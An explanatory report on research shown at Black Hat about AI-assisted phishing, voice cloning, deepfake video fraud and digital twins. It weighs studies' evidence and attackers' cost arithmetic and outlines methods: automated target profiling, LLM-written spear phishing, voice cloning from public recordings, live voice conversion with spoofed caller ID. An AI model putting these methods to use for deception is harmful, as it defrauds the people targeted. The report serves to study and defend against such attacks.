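# Deepfakes, AI-enabled phishing and offensive uses of AI at Black Hat

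## What Black Hat is and how its talks measure AI's help to attackers

Black Hat is a series of computer security conferences where researchers show how attackers can break into systems and fool the people who use them. Jeff Moss, an American hacker, started it in Las Vegas in 1997. He also founded DEF CON, a hacker convention held in the same city the same week. In an early media kit, Black Hat promised "no sales pitches" and reported attendance of 110 in the first year and 1,600 by 2001. Moss sold Black Hat, but not DEF CON, in 2005 for a reported $13.9 million, according to eWeek's *Black Hat, DEF CON Founder Offers Insight Into Security Shows, Trends*. The events company Informa now runs it, and Black Hat (2025) counted 20,000 attendees in Las Vegas in August 2025.

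Black Hat also holds an Asian edition in Singapore and a European one in London, where Black Hat (2025) counted more than 4,500 attendees in December 2025. Its current calendar also lists events in Bengaluru, Riyadh and Toronto, where the event is called SecTor.

A 2016 talk presented phishing messages written by a machine, and later talks have covered cloned voices and AI that hunts for software flaws. All this research tries to measure *uplift*, which is how much better, cheaper or easier an attack becomes with AI than without it. A talk that shows only the attack with AI doesn't establish how much uplift there is.

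### Briefings, keynotes, sponsored sessions and the hall

Black Hat's reputation rests on its *briefings*, research talks that a review board picks from open submissions. Black Hat (2025) scheduled 42 of them for London in 2025; Las Vegas has over 100 a year. In SiliconANGLE's *How peer review keeps Black Hat’s global stage credible* (2026), Suzy Pallett, the president of Black Hat, described thousands of submissions, of which a fraction reach the stage, and a board that works separately from the organisers. (SiliconANGLE's video arm is a paid media partner of the event, so this is the house's own account.)

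In its submission form for London in 2026, Black Hat asks speakers what is new in their work, how much of it they have already published, whether they have told the maker of the affected product, and what a demonstration will show the audience to prove the findings. Applicants must also state whether their employer sells something related to the topic and, if so, how they will stay neutral. Black Hat bans "pay-for-play" briefings and limits the employer's logo to two slides.

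Still, the board judges talks by their proposals. A white paper is optional, and the form has no field requiring anyone outside the team to repeat the experiment. Applications for the December talks in London closed on 22 July. Acceptance means that informed people found the work new and plausible, which is much weaker evidence than replication.

Prominent people give the keynotes, which are mostly argument. In 2025, Black Hat expanded them from the opening slots to talks throughout both main days, with speakers such as Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director (Black Hat, 2025). David Weston argued in a 2026 keynote that AI is changing the economics of attack, according to *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026), by the research firm Forrester. A keynote speaker may be right, and may have seen a lot of private data, but the talk can still give the audience nothing to check.

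Companies pay for sponsored sessions. Black Hat announced over 120 of these for Las Vegas in 2026, about as many as there are briefings. A talk in a large room has not necessarily been reviewed. In 2025, a vice president of product management at Splunk, which sells security software, had a slot on a "Main Stage" that Black Hat (2025) listed separately from the keynotes and the reviewed briefings.

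The exhibition hall has more than 400 exhibitors, according to Black Hat's *The Business Hall*. It also houses Arsenal, where researchers demonstrate open-source tools and take questions. A product demonstration at a booth is an advertisement. It may be truthful, but the exhibitor chooses the target, the script and the number of rehearsals. Forrester's *Black Hat 2025* (2025) reports that offensive security was still at the heart of the briefings, but that the enormous sponsor presence around them made the event feel much like any other security conference.

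### Three attacks and their vocabulary

*Phishing* is sending deceptive messages to make people click, log in, pay or reveal information. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to one person using facts about them, which takes a human some time per victim to do properly. That research and writing is the obvious work to give to a *large language model* (LLM), an AI model that learns from text and writes and reasons in language and code. Researchers often measure how well phishing works by *click-through rate*, the share of recipients who follow the link in a test message.

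Impersonation exploits people's trust in voices and faces they know. A *deepfake* is audio, video or an image that AI generates to imitate a real person. *Voice cloning* uses recordings of a person to create synthetic speech in their voice. *Vishing* is phishing by voice call, and much of it involves no AI. Forrester's analysts thought deepfakes had little presence at Black Hat 2026, but deepfakes have a longer history at the conference than that suggests.

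Attacks on software don't have to deceive a person. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A *proof of concept* is code that shows the flaw can be triggered, and an *exploit* is code that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of a machine. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take weeks of skilled work, so the number of bugs that AI "found" may mean quite different things in different talks. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone finds or uses it. The AI that does this work is now usually an *agent*, an LLM that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. A *harness* is the software around the model that gives it those tools, splits up its work and checks its results.

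### When an attack pays

The same piece of arithmetic fits all of these. Suppose an attacker makes N attempts. Each one succeeds with probability p, a success brings in v, an attempt costs c, and setting the whole thing up costs a fixed sum F. The attacker then earns about

N × (p × v − c) − F

An attempt might be one email, one phone call, or one run of an agent against one program.

AI can raise p, for instance by writing a more convincing message. It can lower c by doing in seconds what takes a person half an hour, or lower F by writing the attacker's tools. It can also reduce the skill that an attack needs, which the formula doesn't show directly. People who couldn't have made the attempt before, however much they spent, now can, so there are more attackers even if no individual attacker makes more money.

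In an invented example, a criminal plans to send 1,000 tailored emails. One in a thousand leads to a payment, and the average payment is $2,000, so each email brings in $2 on average. Paying a person to research and write the emails costs $5 each, and set-up costs $500. The campaign would therefore return 1,000 × ($2 − $5) − $500, a loss of $3,500, so it isn't worth running. If an LLM writes equally persuasive emails for 10 cents each, the success rate p stays the same, but the campaign earns 1,000 × ($2 − $0.10) − $500, a profit of $1,400.

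An experimenter who compared click-through rates for the two sets of emails would correctly find no difference, even though the attack had become profitable.

The lower cost also changes who is worth attacking. Leaving F aside, an attempt pays only if v is greater than c / p. At $5 an email, a success has to be worth more than $5,000. At 10 cents, it has to be worth more than $100, so attackers can profitably target many people who previously had too little money to be worth attacking.

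The formula sets no limit on N once an attempt earns more than it costs. In practice, N is limited because filters adapt, victims run out or grow warier (which lowers p), and someone has to collect and launder the money. The formula also leaves out the risk of prison and doesn't account for spies, who want secrets more than money. It is useful for identifying which variable a piece of evidence is about, but it would be a poor way to forecast crime.

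### What each kind of evidence can show

A live demonstration shows that p was above zero against that target on that day, which is useful to know, especially if people had thought the attack impossible. It doesn't show how far above zero, because speakers choose which runs to show and tend to leave out the failures. If an agent takes over a test machine once in fifty runs, at $20 a run, each success costs $1,000 (c / p). An audience that sees only the successful run will think it costs $20. Speakers can also easily leave out the cost of building the harness, which belongs in F.

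Controlled trials come closer to measuring uplift. Researchers send AI-written and human-written messages to comparable groups of people and count the clicks. This measures the difference in only the first stage of p, since a click is not yet a stolen password or a payment. The result depends on who the recipients were and just as much on how good the human writers were, because AI that looks impressive against a lazy template can look ordinary against an expert.

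Some speakers report instead on *red team* work, in which an organisation hires or authorises people to attack it as a test. These tests involve real staff and defences, but a few clients are not a representative sample, and the team chooses which cases to present.

A demonstration at Black Hat can show that a technique works, but not whether real attackers use it. That takes evidence from *in the wild*, meaning from actual attacks, such as incident reports, logs and records of losses. Criminals may ignore a technique that has worked on stage for years because an older method still makes them money, and they also use techniques that were never presented at the conference. Evidence from real attacks can be incomplete too. A victim's logs may show that a phishing email arrived but not whether a person or a machine wrote it, so investigators can undercount the use of AI as well as overcount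 it.

Most of this evidence comes from sources with a commercial interest. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), a study of the week's talks, notes that some vendors present research that breaks things and then sell the mitigation. Semgrep itself sells code-scanning tools and sponsored the events. Such research can still be correct, but the commercial interest makes the missing numbers matter more, above all the count of failed attempts and the result without AI.

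Semgrep's staff also ran text analysis on 556 transcripts of talks from 2025 and found that the average stance was sceptical at all three events they covered. This scepticism was barely visible in the abstracts. Semgrep points out that an abstract is a pitch, and speakers hedge only once they are on stage. Published programmes are therefore a risky guide to what speakers will claim, and the available counts of AI talks for 2026 rest largely on them.

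### How much of the programme is about AI

About a week before the Las Vegas event, Rousseau (2026), in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, classed 35 of the 121 scheduled briefings, nearly 29%, as relevant to AI security, AI red teaming or LLM-assisted attack. Rousseau's employer, Straiker, sells security for AI agents, and the category is broad. Its largest group is attacks *on* AI agents. Only nine talks are listed under LLMs as offensive weapons, and one of those is about recovering from ransomware. A few others could arguably be added, such as a talk from the chipmaker NVIDIA on a cheap model that its researchers tuned to attack agents. But nine talks are about 7% of the schedule, and that is a better estimate than 29% of the share that deals with AI's help to attackers.

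Semgrep's count is wider and more consistent, because its staff tagged 2,295 talks from 2025 and 2026 against one fixed list of 27 topics. The share of talks that dealt with AI or machine learning rose by ten percentage points in a year. The number that paired AI with offence rose from 23 to 47, while the number that paired it with defence fell from 19 to 17.

These figures are limited evidence about Black Hat because they pool it with DEF CON and BSidesLV, a smaller and much cheaper conference held the same week. DEF CON had 874 sessions in 2025, against 249 for Black Hat and BSidesLV together, and Semgrep's text gives no share for Black Hat alone. The split into offence and defence is also based on the words used in the talks, and it evidently left most AI talks unsorted, since DEF CON alone had 105 talks in 2025 with AI as a primary theme and the two categories for that year total 42.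 The doubling probably reflects a real change in what researchers work on, but 47 talks is only about 4% of a year's total.

Data for earlier years are patchier. The security newsletter tl;dr sec found over 60 AI talks across the same three events in 2024, but it used its own method, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Semgrep's series. By that year, Black Hat already had a track called "AI, ML, & Data Science" (Black Hat, 2024). The review board member in charge of the Human Factors track, which suits work on phishing and impersonation, has since widened its description to include "interesting" uses of generative AI, according to Shostack + Friends' *Blackhat and Human Factors*. For scale, Cohen's *BHStats* counts 1,143 briefings in Las Vegas from 2016 to 2026, though the 2026 count is provisional.

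As of 5 December, the next edition, Black Hat Europe 2026, is due to run from 7 to 10 December at the Excel centre in London, with training courses followed by a two-day main conference, according to Help Net Security's *Black Hat Europe 2026*. In October, Black Hat (2026) put AI and autonomous threats first among its themes. The keynote announcement of 5 November from Black Hat (2026) says the keynotes will cover AI security blind spots, including gaps in the oversight of autonomous systems, with speakers such as a leading AI safety researcher, a cybercrime investigator and a security journalist.

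## Phishing messages written by AI

Automated spear phishing has five steps: choosing targets, gathering public facts about them, writing the messages, sending them, and counting the clicks. Ordinary mailing software can do the last two, so researchers have mostly worked on the first three.

### SNAP_R and GPT-3

At Black Hat in 2016, Seymour and Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, presented *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*. Their tool, SNAP_R, automated all five steps on Twitter. It grouped users by their profiles and picked those who looked easy to fool or worth fooling. It then found a topic each target often posted about, generated a tweet on it with a link, and posted it at an hour when the target was usually active.

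Seymour and Tully used two kinds of model to write the tweets. A Markov model picks each word from those that tend to follow the previous one. It doesn't use the rest of the sentence, so it often produces nonsense. Training one on a target's own posts took seconds. The alternative was a recurrent neural network, which can use context from earlier in the sentence. Seymour and Tully trained theirs on more than two million tweets, which took five and a half days on a rented machine and cost about $86, at 65 cents an hour. They admitted that the grammar was bad and chose Twitter partly because its users tolerated broken English. LLMs have since replaced both methods because they write fluently and need no training on each target.

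In the pilot, SNAP_R sent posts to 90 people who had used the hashtag #cat. After two days the click-through rate was "between 30% and 66%". According to the slides, a link-shortening service logged 27 clicks (30% of 90) known to have come through Twitter. It also logged clicks of unknown origin, some possibly from bots, and counting clicks by unique location gives the 66%. The lower figure is the one to use because the origin of its clicks is known.

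In their white paper, Seymour and Tully compared this result with 5–14% for mass phishing and 45% for large-scale manual spear phishing. Those figures came from work that other researchers published in 2006 and 2014 and involved different people and messages. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of Twitter, where people often click on short links from strangers.

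In a two-hour contest, SNAP_R reached 819 targets and got 275 clicks, while one person reached about 200 and got 49. SNAP_R got 5.6 times as many clicks mostly because it reached 4.1 times as many people. Its click-through rate was only about 1.4 times as high (34% against 25%), and the person was a weak baseline because they pasted the same messages under different hashtags.

By 2021, anyone OpenAI approved could pay to use an LLM. In *Turing in a Box*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021) describe using OpenAI's GPT-3 to write phishing emails at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. They fed targets' public profiles to a commercial personality-analysis service, built for sales and recruitment, and gave its advice to GPT-3. They found the drafts "impressive but unreliable", and people still had to select and edit them. One draft set a deadline in 2018 and blanked out part of its reply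 address.

Lim and colleagues tested the emails in three authorised exercises. In the first round, the AI's mass emails and the human-written ones each went to 152 people, in groups of 25, 117 and 10. They reported that the AI did better than the manual workflow, but acknowledged limitations in the testing. Two of the groups were so small that a single click changes the rate by four percentage points in the group of 25 and by ten in the group of 10.

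The team also reported that the AI did well at spear phishing, but this second round went to only 17 people, all of whom had already clicked once. The team had no human-written spear phishing to compare it with, having dropped that after the manual workflow did poorly in the first round. However, browsers flagged the AI's phishing domain during the spear phishing, which probably reduced its clicks. The exercises showed that a rented model could do much of a red team's writing, but not that it wrote better than people.

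### The V-Triad and two trials with volunteers

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues presented a randomised trial at Black Hat in 2023, in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*. They recruited 112 people around Harvard, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them into four groups of about 28. Everyone got an email about a Starbucks gift. The control group got an existing phishing email, and the other three groups got emails written by GPT-4, by hand using a method called the V-Triad, or by a combination of the two.

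The V-Triad is a set of rules for deceptive messages, drawn from real ones. It has three parts:

- *Credibility* is whether the message looks genuine, for instance because it uses a known brand and the recipient's name.
- *Compatibility* is whether it makes sense for this person to receive it now. A link to next term's timetable works on a student who is waiting for one.
- *Customizability* is whether the message behaves as people expect such things to behave, down to the unsubscribe link.

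The human team included Arun Vishwanath, who invented the method, set it out in his 2022 book *The Weakest Link*, and co-authored the trial. GPT-4, by contrast, worked from a one-sentence request.

| Email | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Control | 19–28% |
| GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| V-Triad, by hand | 69–79% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad | 43–81% |

The results are ranges because only 77 of the 112 people answered the follow-up message. The lower figures count everyone, while the higher ones leave out people who neither clicked nor replied, on the assumption that they rarely read their email. The lower figures are safer because they include everyone who was randomly assigned to each group. By the lower figures, the V-Triad clearly beat GPT-4, but it is unclear whether adding the V-Triad to GPT-4 helped.

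However, everyone in a group got the same email, so the trial was more a comparison of four emails than of four methods. The V-Triad email had a logo and mentioned Harvard, the recipients' university. The GPT-4 email didn't mention Harvard, although that was part of the request.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, in a journal in February 2026. Its click-through rates had already appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and the models also date from 2024. This time the software also researched the volunteers. An agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for each one and compiled a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write an email. The profile was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases and described the wrong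 person in 4%.

The 101 volunteers clicked on 12% of the control emails, 54% of those written by human experts, 54% of the fully automated ones and 56% of the AI-written ones that a human had checked and could edit. The trial was too small to show that AI had caught up with experts in about a year.

The usual 95% margin of error for a click-through rate p among n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

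With p = 0.54 and n = 25, roughly the size of each group, that is 0.195, or about ±20 percentage points. The true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from 34% to 74%, and the same goes for the experts. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap d between two rates that average p:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Distinguishing a rate of 54% from one of 64% would require about 390 people per group (16 × 0.59 × 0.41 / 0.01). Heiding and colleagues had planned for a large effect, and their 101 participants were enough to establish that 54% is higher than 12%. But they could easily have missed a sizeable advantage for either the AI or the experts.

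The experts' task also differed from the AI's, because they wrote one email about a cross-disciplinary research project for their whole group, while the AI researched each recipient. A formatting mistake in 11 of the 24 expert emails stretched the link over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. With numbers this small, the difference may well be noise, but it shows how imprecise the 54% click rate for the expert emails is.

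### Field experiments on thousands of employees

Volunteers who have signed up for emails aren't typical targets, but sending spear phishing to people who haven't raises ethical problems. For this reason, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants to rate emails instead of trying to fool the people the emails were written for. A few teams have avoided this problem by working within an employer's own security training.

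In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails written by an LLM and by communications professionals on about 9,000 staff and student workers at a large American university. Lateral phishing comes from inside the organisation, typically from a colleague's hijacked account. The LLM's emails did about as well as the professionals' emails, and better in a scenario built around current events. However, the emails were templates, written without research on individual recipients.

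The best evidence so far on personalised phishing emails comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), presented in August at USENIX Security, an academic conference. The study targeted all 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Given an email address, the software searched the web, summarised what it found, chose a plausible sender and wrote the message. A senior researcher did the same job by hand for 100 people, with five minutes for research and two for writing for each. Other staff got generic emails, some written by a human and some by an LLM.

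Generic emails did equally badly whether the researcher or the LLM wrote them, with click rates of 4.1% and 3.7%. When the emails were personalised, 10.0% of recipients clicked on the LLM's and 24.2% (24 of 99) clicked on the researcher's. The researcher was still well ahead after allowing for a margin of error of about ±8 points on the 24.2% figure.

Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation by LLM "almost triples the click rate". *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work, gives the increase as both "three times" and 2.4 times. These figures are probably too high, because the software could personalise emails only for people with information online, and most of the generic emails went to people without any, who clicked less. As a check, the team also sent generic emails to 600 people with an online presence. Of the 547 that arrived,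 32 (5.9%) got a click, compared with 330 (10.4%) of the 3,177 personalised AI emails that arrived. On this fairer comparison, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, an effect far too large to be due to chance.

Personalized emails worked less well on the third of targets with the longest profiles. Only 6.3% of this group clicked, against more than 12% of the other targets, and generic emails did nearly as well with this group (5.5%). Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased and went off topic when given long profiles, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. People with a large online presence may also be warier.

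The human's lead over AI may not last, because the team used small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, that run on a single graphics card. They chose these to match an attacker who wants to avoid commercial services. A brief trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles. The staff had been through phishing training and knew that a test was coming, which probably lowered all the rates, but the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, which raised them. Models have improved a great deal since, so 10% is better read as a minimum for what AI can do with such a workforce than as a current estimate.

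### What a campaign earns

Heiding and colleagues also estimated in 2026 what such attacks would earn, and concluded that AI makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Their model is close to the attacker's arithmetic set out earlier, with the chance of success split in two. The expected profit from one email is

m × p × q − (w × t + C)

Here m is the money from one successful attack, p is the click-through rate, and q is the chance that a click leads to money. For the costs, w is the hourly wage the attacker could earn elsewhere, t is the time spent, and C is the cost of computing and internet domains.

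They set m at $136, an industry estimate, and took p from their own trial. They set w at either the average American wage of $34.55 an hour or a global average of $2.25. Nobody has good data on q, so they substituted a marketing figure, the share of clicks that turn into sales, which runs from 0.6% in real estate to 7.9% in food and drink, with a median of 2.35%.

At the median and the global wage, an AI email brings in $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or $1.72. It costs 5 cents plus one minute of someone's time, about 9 cents in all, which leaves $1.63. An expert's email brings in almost the same amount, $1.73, but takes half an hour and costs $1.14, which leaves about 60 cents. The AI's operator sends 60 emails an hour and makes $98, while the expert sends two and makes $1.20.

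The large gain comes almost entirely from t, the time spent per email, and the value of t for experts is questionable. The model sets it at half an hour, although in the trial the experts wrote one email for everybody. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. Including that time would shrink the gain, because an attacker has to do that work however the email was written.

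The team estimated that building the tool adds 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. At the global wage, a campaign then needs 9,878 targets to break even at the median q, 2,832 at the highest and 45,860 at the lowest. These numbers assume that more than half of the recipients click. At the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, the break-even point for the median q rises to about 69,000 targets. A criminal group could run a campaign that large, but it would take more than a small effort aimed at one mid-sized company.

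Phishing with AI costs much less per click than phishing by a skilled human, even though fewer of the AI's emails work. In Braunschweig, the AI's emails cost about 3 cents each, excluding set-up and the operator's time, and 10% of them worked, so each click cost 30 cents. The researcher's emails had a 24.2% click-through rate, but each took seven minutes, which cost 26 cents at the global wage or about $4 at the American one. That comes to $1.08 or nearly $17 per click.

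For criminals who now send the same email to everyone, personalisation raises both the cost and the success rate. It adds about 3 cents to an email that cost next to nothing and, by the fairer comparison, brings 4.5 more clicks per hundred emails. At the median q, a click is worth $3.20, so the extra clicks earn about 14 cents per email, well above the added cost. At the lowest q, they earn less than 4 cents, so personalisation is hardly worth the effort.

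### Using LLMs to catch phishing

The language models that write phishing emails can also be used to detect them. In their 2023 trial, Heiding and colleagues showed emails to four chatbots and asked what the sender intended. Claude did best, recognising three of the four control emails as phishing but only one of the four written by GPT-4. When asked instead how suspicious each email was, Claude flagged all four GPT-4 emails and all four V-Triad emails. With only four emails per category, each email changes the detection rate by 25 percentage points, and a detector that misses half of all phishing emails would still catch all four one time in 16.

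The 2026 paper reports a much larger test, with 381 emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o, given the same emails, detected only 15% of the AI-written ones that had gone to the volunteers, so detection depends heavily on the choice of model.

Claude's 97.25% detection rate is based on 363 phishing emails, 301 of which the team had generated with AI from a single prompt template. Claude caught all 301 but missed ten of the 53 everyday phishing emails. It often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, a clue that is missing in lateral phishing, where the email comes from a colleague's hijacked account.

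The test produced no false alarms, but it included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing it. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that phishing makes up roughly 1% of email. In a batch of 1,000, such a filter would catch nearly all of the ten phishing emails but also flag about 150 of the 990 legitimate ones, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The true false-alarm rate may be far lower, but measuring it would take thousands of legitimate emails.

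Attackers can also rewrite their messages in response. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found both existing filters and LLM-based detectors inadequate against emails rephrased by LLM agents. Conventional filters are easy to improve on, though. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 emails with an LLM at $3 to $9. At the lowest value of q, screening pays for itself once phishing makes up more than 0.7% to 2.6% of incoming mail, depending on the model.

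## Cloned voices and faces

An attacker who imitates a voice or face may be trying to fool a machine or a person. Some banks and devices identify people by voice, so an attacker can use a clone to try to fool their software. Otherwise the target is someone who knows and trusts the voice or face.

### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning starts with recordings of the person the attacker wants to imitate. Software converts the recordings into spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is from moment to moment. A neural network uses these to learn what makes the voice recognisable, such as its pitch, tone and rhythm. It can then produce spectrograms of sentences the person never spoke, and a program called a vocoder turns those into sound.

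The input can be text or speech. With *text-to-speech*, the attacker types a sentence and the software speaks it in the cloned voice. With *voice conversion*, the attacker talks into a microphone, and the software separates the words from the attacker's voice and rebuilds them in the target's voice.

For years, neither method could sustain a conversation. Conversion tools mostly worked on finished recordings, and typing was too slow. Even at 60 words a minute, a 15-word answer takes 15 seconds to type, and most people would notice a silence that long on the phone. Attackers could prepare sentences in advance, but they would have no answer ready for an unexpected question.

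### Machines that check a voice

Delay doesn't matter when a voice check asks for a fixed phrase. Seymour and Aqil (2018) told Black Hat in *Your Voice is My Passport* that text-to-speech could fool such checks. Seymour had co-written SNAP_R, the Twitter phishing tool, and both now worked at Salesforce.

Seymour and Aqil first used Lyrebird, a commercial service that built a voice from 30 set sentences, and tried the cloned voices on Apple's Siri and a public test version of Microsoft's speaker recognition. Lyrebird worked well for Seymour but not for Aqil. In the DEF CON version of *Your Voice is My Passport*, given a day later, they showed Microsoft's system rejecting Aqil's real voice and accepting a clone of Seymour's. They also mentioned Schwab, a bank whose customers could log in by saying that their voice was their password. They didn't test Schwab's system or Google's, so the talk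 didn't show that a criminal could get into a bank account this way.

Few targets will read 30 sentences aloud for an attacker, so Seymour and Aqil also tried public recordings. Researchers at the time thought a good synthetic voice needed about 24 hours of transcribed speech. The pair got five to ten minutes of good audio from Seymour's talks on YouTube. They made sped-up and slowed-down copies, which gave them about 30 times as much material. That was still five hours at most, and the copies added no new words.

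They closed the gap with *transfer learning*. They trained a model on a large public library of someone else's speech, then trained it further on Seymour's. The model learned how to speak from the library and how to sound like Seymour from his recordings. Training took about two days and a night, and the whole project about a month.

Seymour and Aqil said this version was good enough to start breaking voice checks, though less consistent than Lyrebird. They gave no success rate. Tom's Guide's *Your Voice Is No Longer Your Own* reported that the speech still sounded a bit robotic. That would be a problem in a phone call to a colleague, but the pair only cared whether it passed the voice check. They advised companies to treat a matching voice as weak evidence of identity and to require other proof.

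### Canham's framework and the Arup fraud

*Deepfake Social Engineering* (Canham, 2021), presented at Black Hat, proposes a way to classify scams that use synthetic media, meaning text, sound or images that software has generated or altered. Canham, a psychologist and former cybercrime investigator, thought that calling one attack "more sophisticated" than another hid too many differences, because a text-only scam can use elaborate software and a fake video can be a simple recording. The framework therefore has five separate dimensions. The fraud against Arup, a British engineering and design company, illustrates them.

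In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a video meeting about confidential transactions. The fraudsters had used YouTube videos to fake everyone else in the meeting, police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

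| Dimension | Canham's categories | The Arup fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Text, audio, images or video, or a combination | Combination of email, video with sound, and instant messages |
| Control | Human, software or both | Apparently human |
| Familiarity | Unfamiliar, familiar or close | Familiar (a senior executive and other staff) |
| Interactivity | Pre-recorded, slow exchange (email), quick exchange (chat) or real time | Pre-recorded video, with email before it and chat after it |
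| Intended target | One or many; human or machine | One human |

The employee was watching a recording that looked like a live meeting and had no interaction with the fraudsters during it, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to legislators in June 2024. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by instant message. Since they took no questions during the meeting, they didn't have to generate fake replies without a noticeable delay.

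In 2021, Canham expected fake video calls that a person would control live, but knew of no real cases. The Arup fraudsters succeeded without live control. Hong Kong police believe that another fraudster also played altered public footage during a nearly 30-minute call in May 2024 that cost a trading company almost HK$4 million (about $500,000).

The Arup case alone can't show how much the deepfake added. An email from a supposed boss, followed by payment instructions, is ordinary *business email compromise*, a fraud that works without video. But the employee was suspicious at first, so the fraud may well have failed without the deepfake.

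Canham recommended office rules over detection software, which was hard to use during a call and which most people didn't have. Canham listed four:

- colleagues agree on a secret question and answer;
- executives state which requests they will never make;
- two people approve any large payment;
- staff confirm requests through a different channel.

Either of the last two would probably have stopped the Arup fraud. The check has to go through a different channel from the request. Canham once interviewed a victim who had checked a suspicious email by replying to it, and the criminal who controlled the mailbox replied that the request was genuine.

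### Digital twins

A *digital twin* of a person is a model of how they talk, think or decide, built from data about them. In principle, an attacker could rehearse a scam on the twin until it worked, then try it on the person.

Sawyer and Canham (2025), in *Evil Digital Twin, Too*, returned to Black Hat to score their 2023 predictions. They had predicted that digital twins would spread, LLMs would carry out social engineering and become more persuasive than humans, well-meant chatbots would turn bad, and people and AI would work together on red teams. They had expected this to take five years, but said it had all happened within 30 months.

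This marking was generous. The 2023 talk was only 24 months old, so a 30-month window includes events from before it. Their example of a chatbot turning bad was CarynAI, a paid digital twin of the influencer Caryn Marjorie. It launched in May 2023 and was reportedly producing sexually explicit content by June, two months before they made the prediction on stage. For social engineering by LLMs, they cited a 1,265% rise in phishing emails, a figure they credited to the security company SentinelOne. That rise doesn't show that LLMs wrote the emails or that the emails fooled more people.

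The claim about persuasion has better support. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) presented research by the UK's AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants. AI systems beat humans at deception, and frontier models showed gains in persuasion of 12 to 16 percentage points. But these results concern AI's influence in general, and don't show that rehearsing on a model of one victim helps.

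Sawyer and Canham demonstrated a twin of John Roberts, the US Chief Justice, using a model built from his public speeches and writings. They gave it a knowledge cutoff of one year and compared its votes with his in six cases. That is a small test, and few people leave as large a public record as a Chief Justice. Predicting someone's votes also doesn't show that a model could help manipulate them.

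Sawyer and Canham's new predictions included criminals using twins of their victims for "whaling", which is phishing aimed at senior people. Conference Intel's *The First 30 Months of Psychological Manipulation of Humans by AI*, an automated summary that gets the speaker's name wrong, describes attackers running a campaign against a twin thousands of times before contacting the real person. Sawyer and Canham presented this as a forecast, not a tested result. The phishing experiment in Braunschweig gives some reason for doubt, since its personalised emails did worst with the people who had the longest profiles.

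### Live calls in a cloned voice

By 2025, attackers could convert one voice into another fast enough for a phone call. *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing* describes a system that Alobera, López and Lasa built at the security company NCC Group. It was not a Black Hat talk; the company published the work on its website in September 2025.

The team needed only minutes of public recordings, from which they removed noise and other people's voices. They then adapted an existing model to the target, much as Seymour and Aqil had done. A laptop with a modest graphics card could train it in a few hours. During a call, the software changed the caller's voice as they spoke, and the team used a decades-old trick to fake the number on the victim's screen.

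NCC Group used the system in authorised tests on clients. Its callers obtained confidential information and persuaded staff to reset passwords and change email addresses. Alobera and colleagues don't report how many calls they made or how many failed. A voice-phishing specialist studied how the target spoke and how the client's company worked, and wrote scripts for the calls. Calls prepared this way might often have succeeded without a clone, so the tests don't show how much the cloned voice added.

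None of the Black Hat talks described here measured how often a clone fools people, as the phishing studies did by counting clicks. In 2021, Canham listed people's ability to detect deepfake videos as a question for future research. A red team with enough clients could measure the effect of voice cloning by having the same callers use the same scripts, with a cloned voice on a randomly chosen half of the calls. If 30% of ordinary calls and 50% of cloned ones succeeded, detecting that gap would take about 96 calls per group (16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.2²), by the rule of thumb used for the phishing trials. That is a lot of skilled phone calls, but possible for a large company.

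Unlike AI-written email, live conversion doesn't lower c much, because a person still has to make each call, but it may raise p, the chance of success. It therefore suits large thefts. Business email compromise cost an average of about $123,000 per complaint in 2025, according to figures in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). For a theft of that size, raising p by one percentage point is worth about $1,230 per call, which could easily pay for a few hours of training on a laptop.

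Cloning has probably become easier since. Lyu (2025), a computer scientist whose laboratory makes a deepfake detector, writes in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that a few seconds of audio are now enough for a convincing clone. Lyu also expected scammers to start using fake video that reacts in real time. NCC Group hadn't managed that in 2025, partly because it had trouble synchronizing the altered sound and picture.

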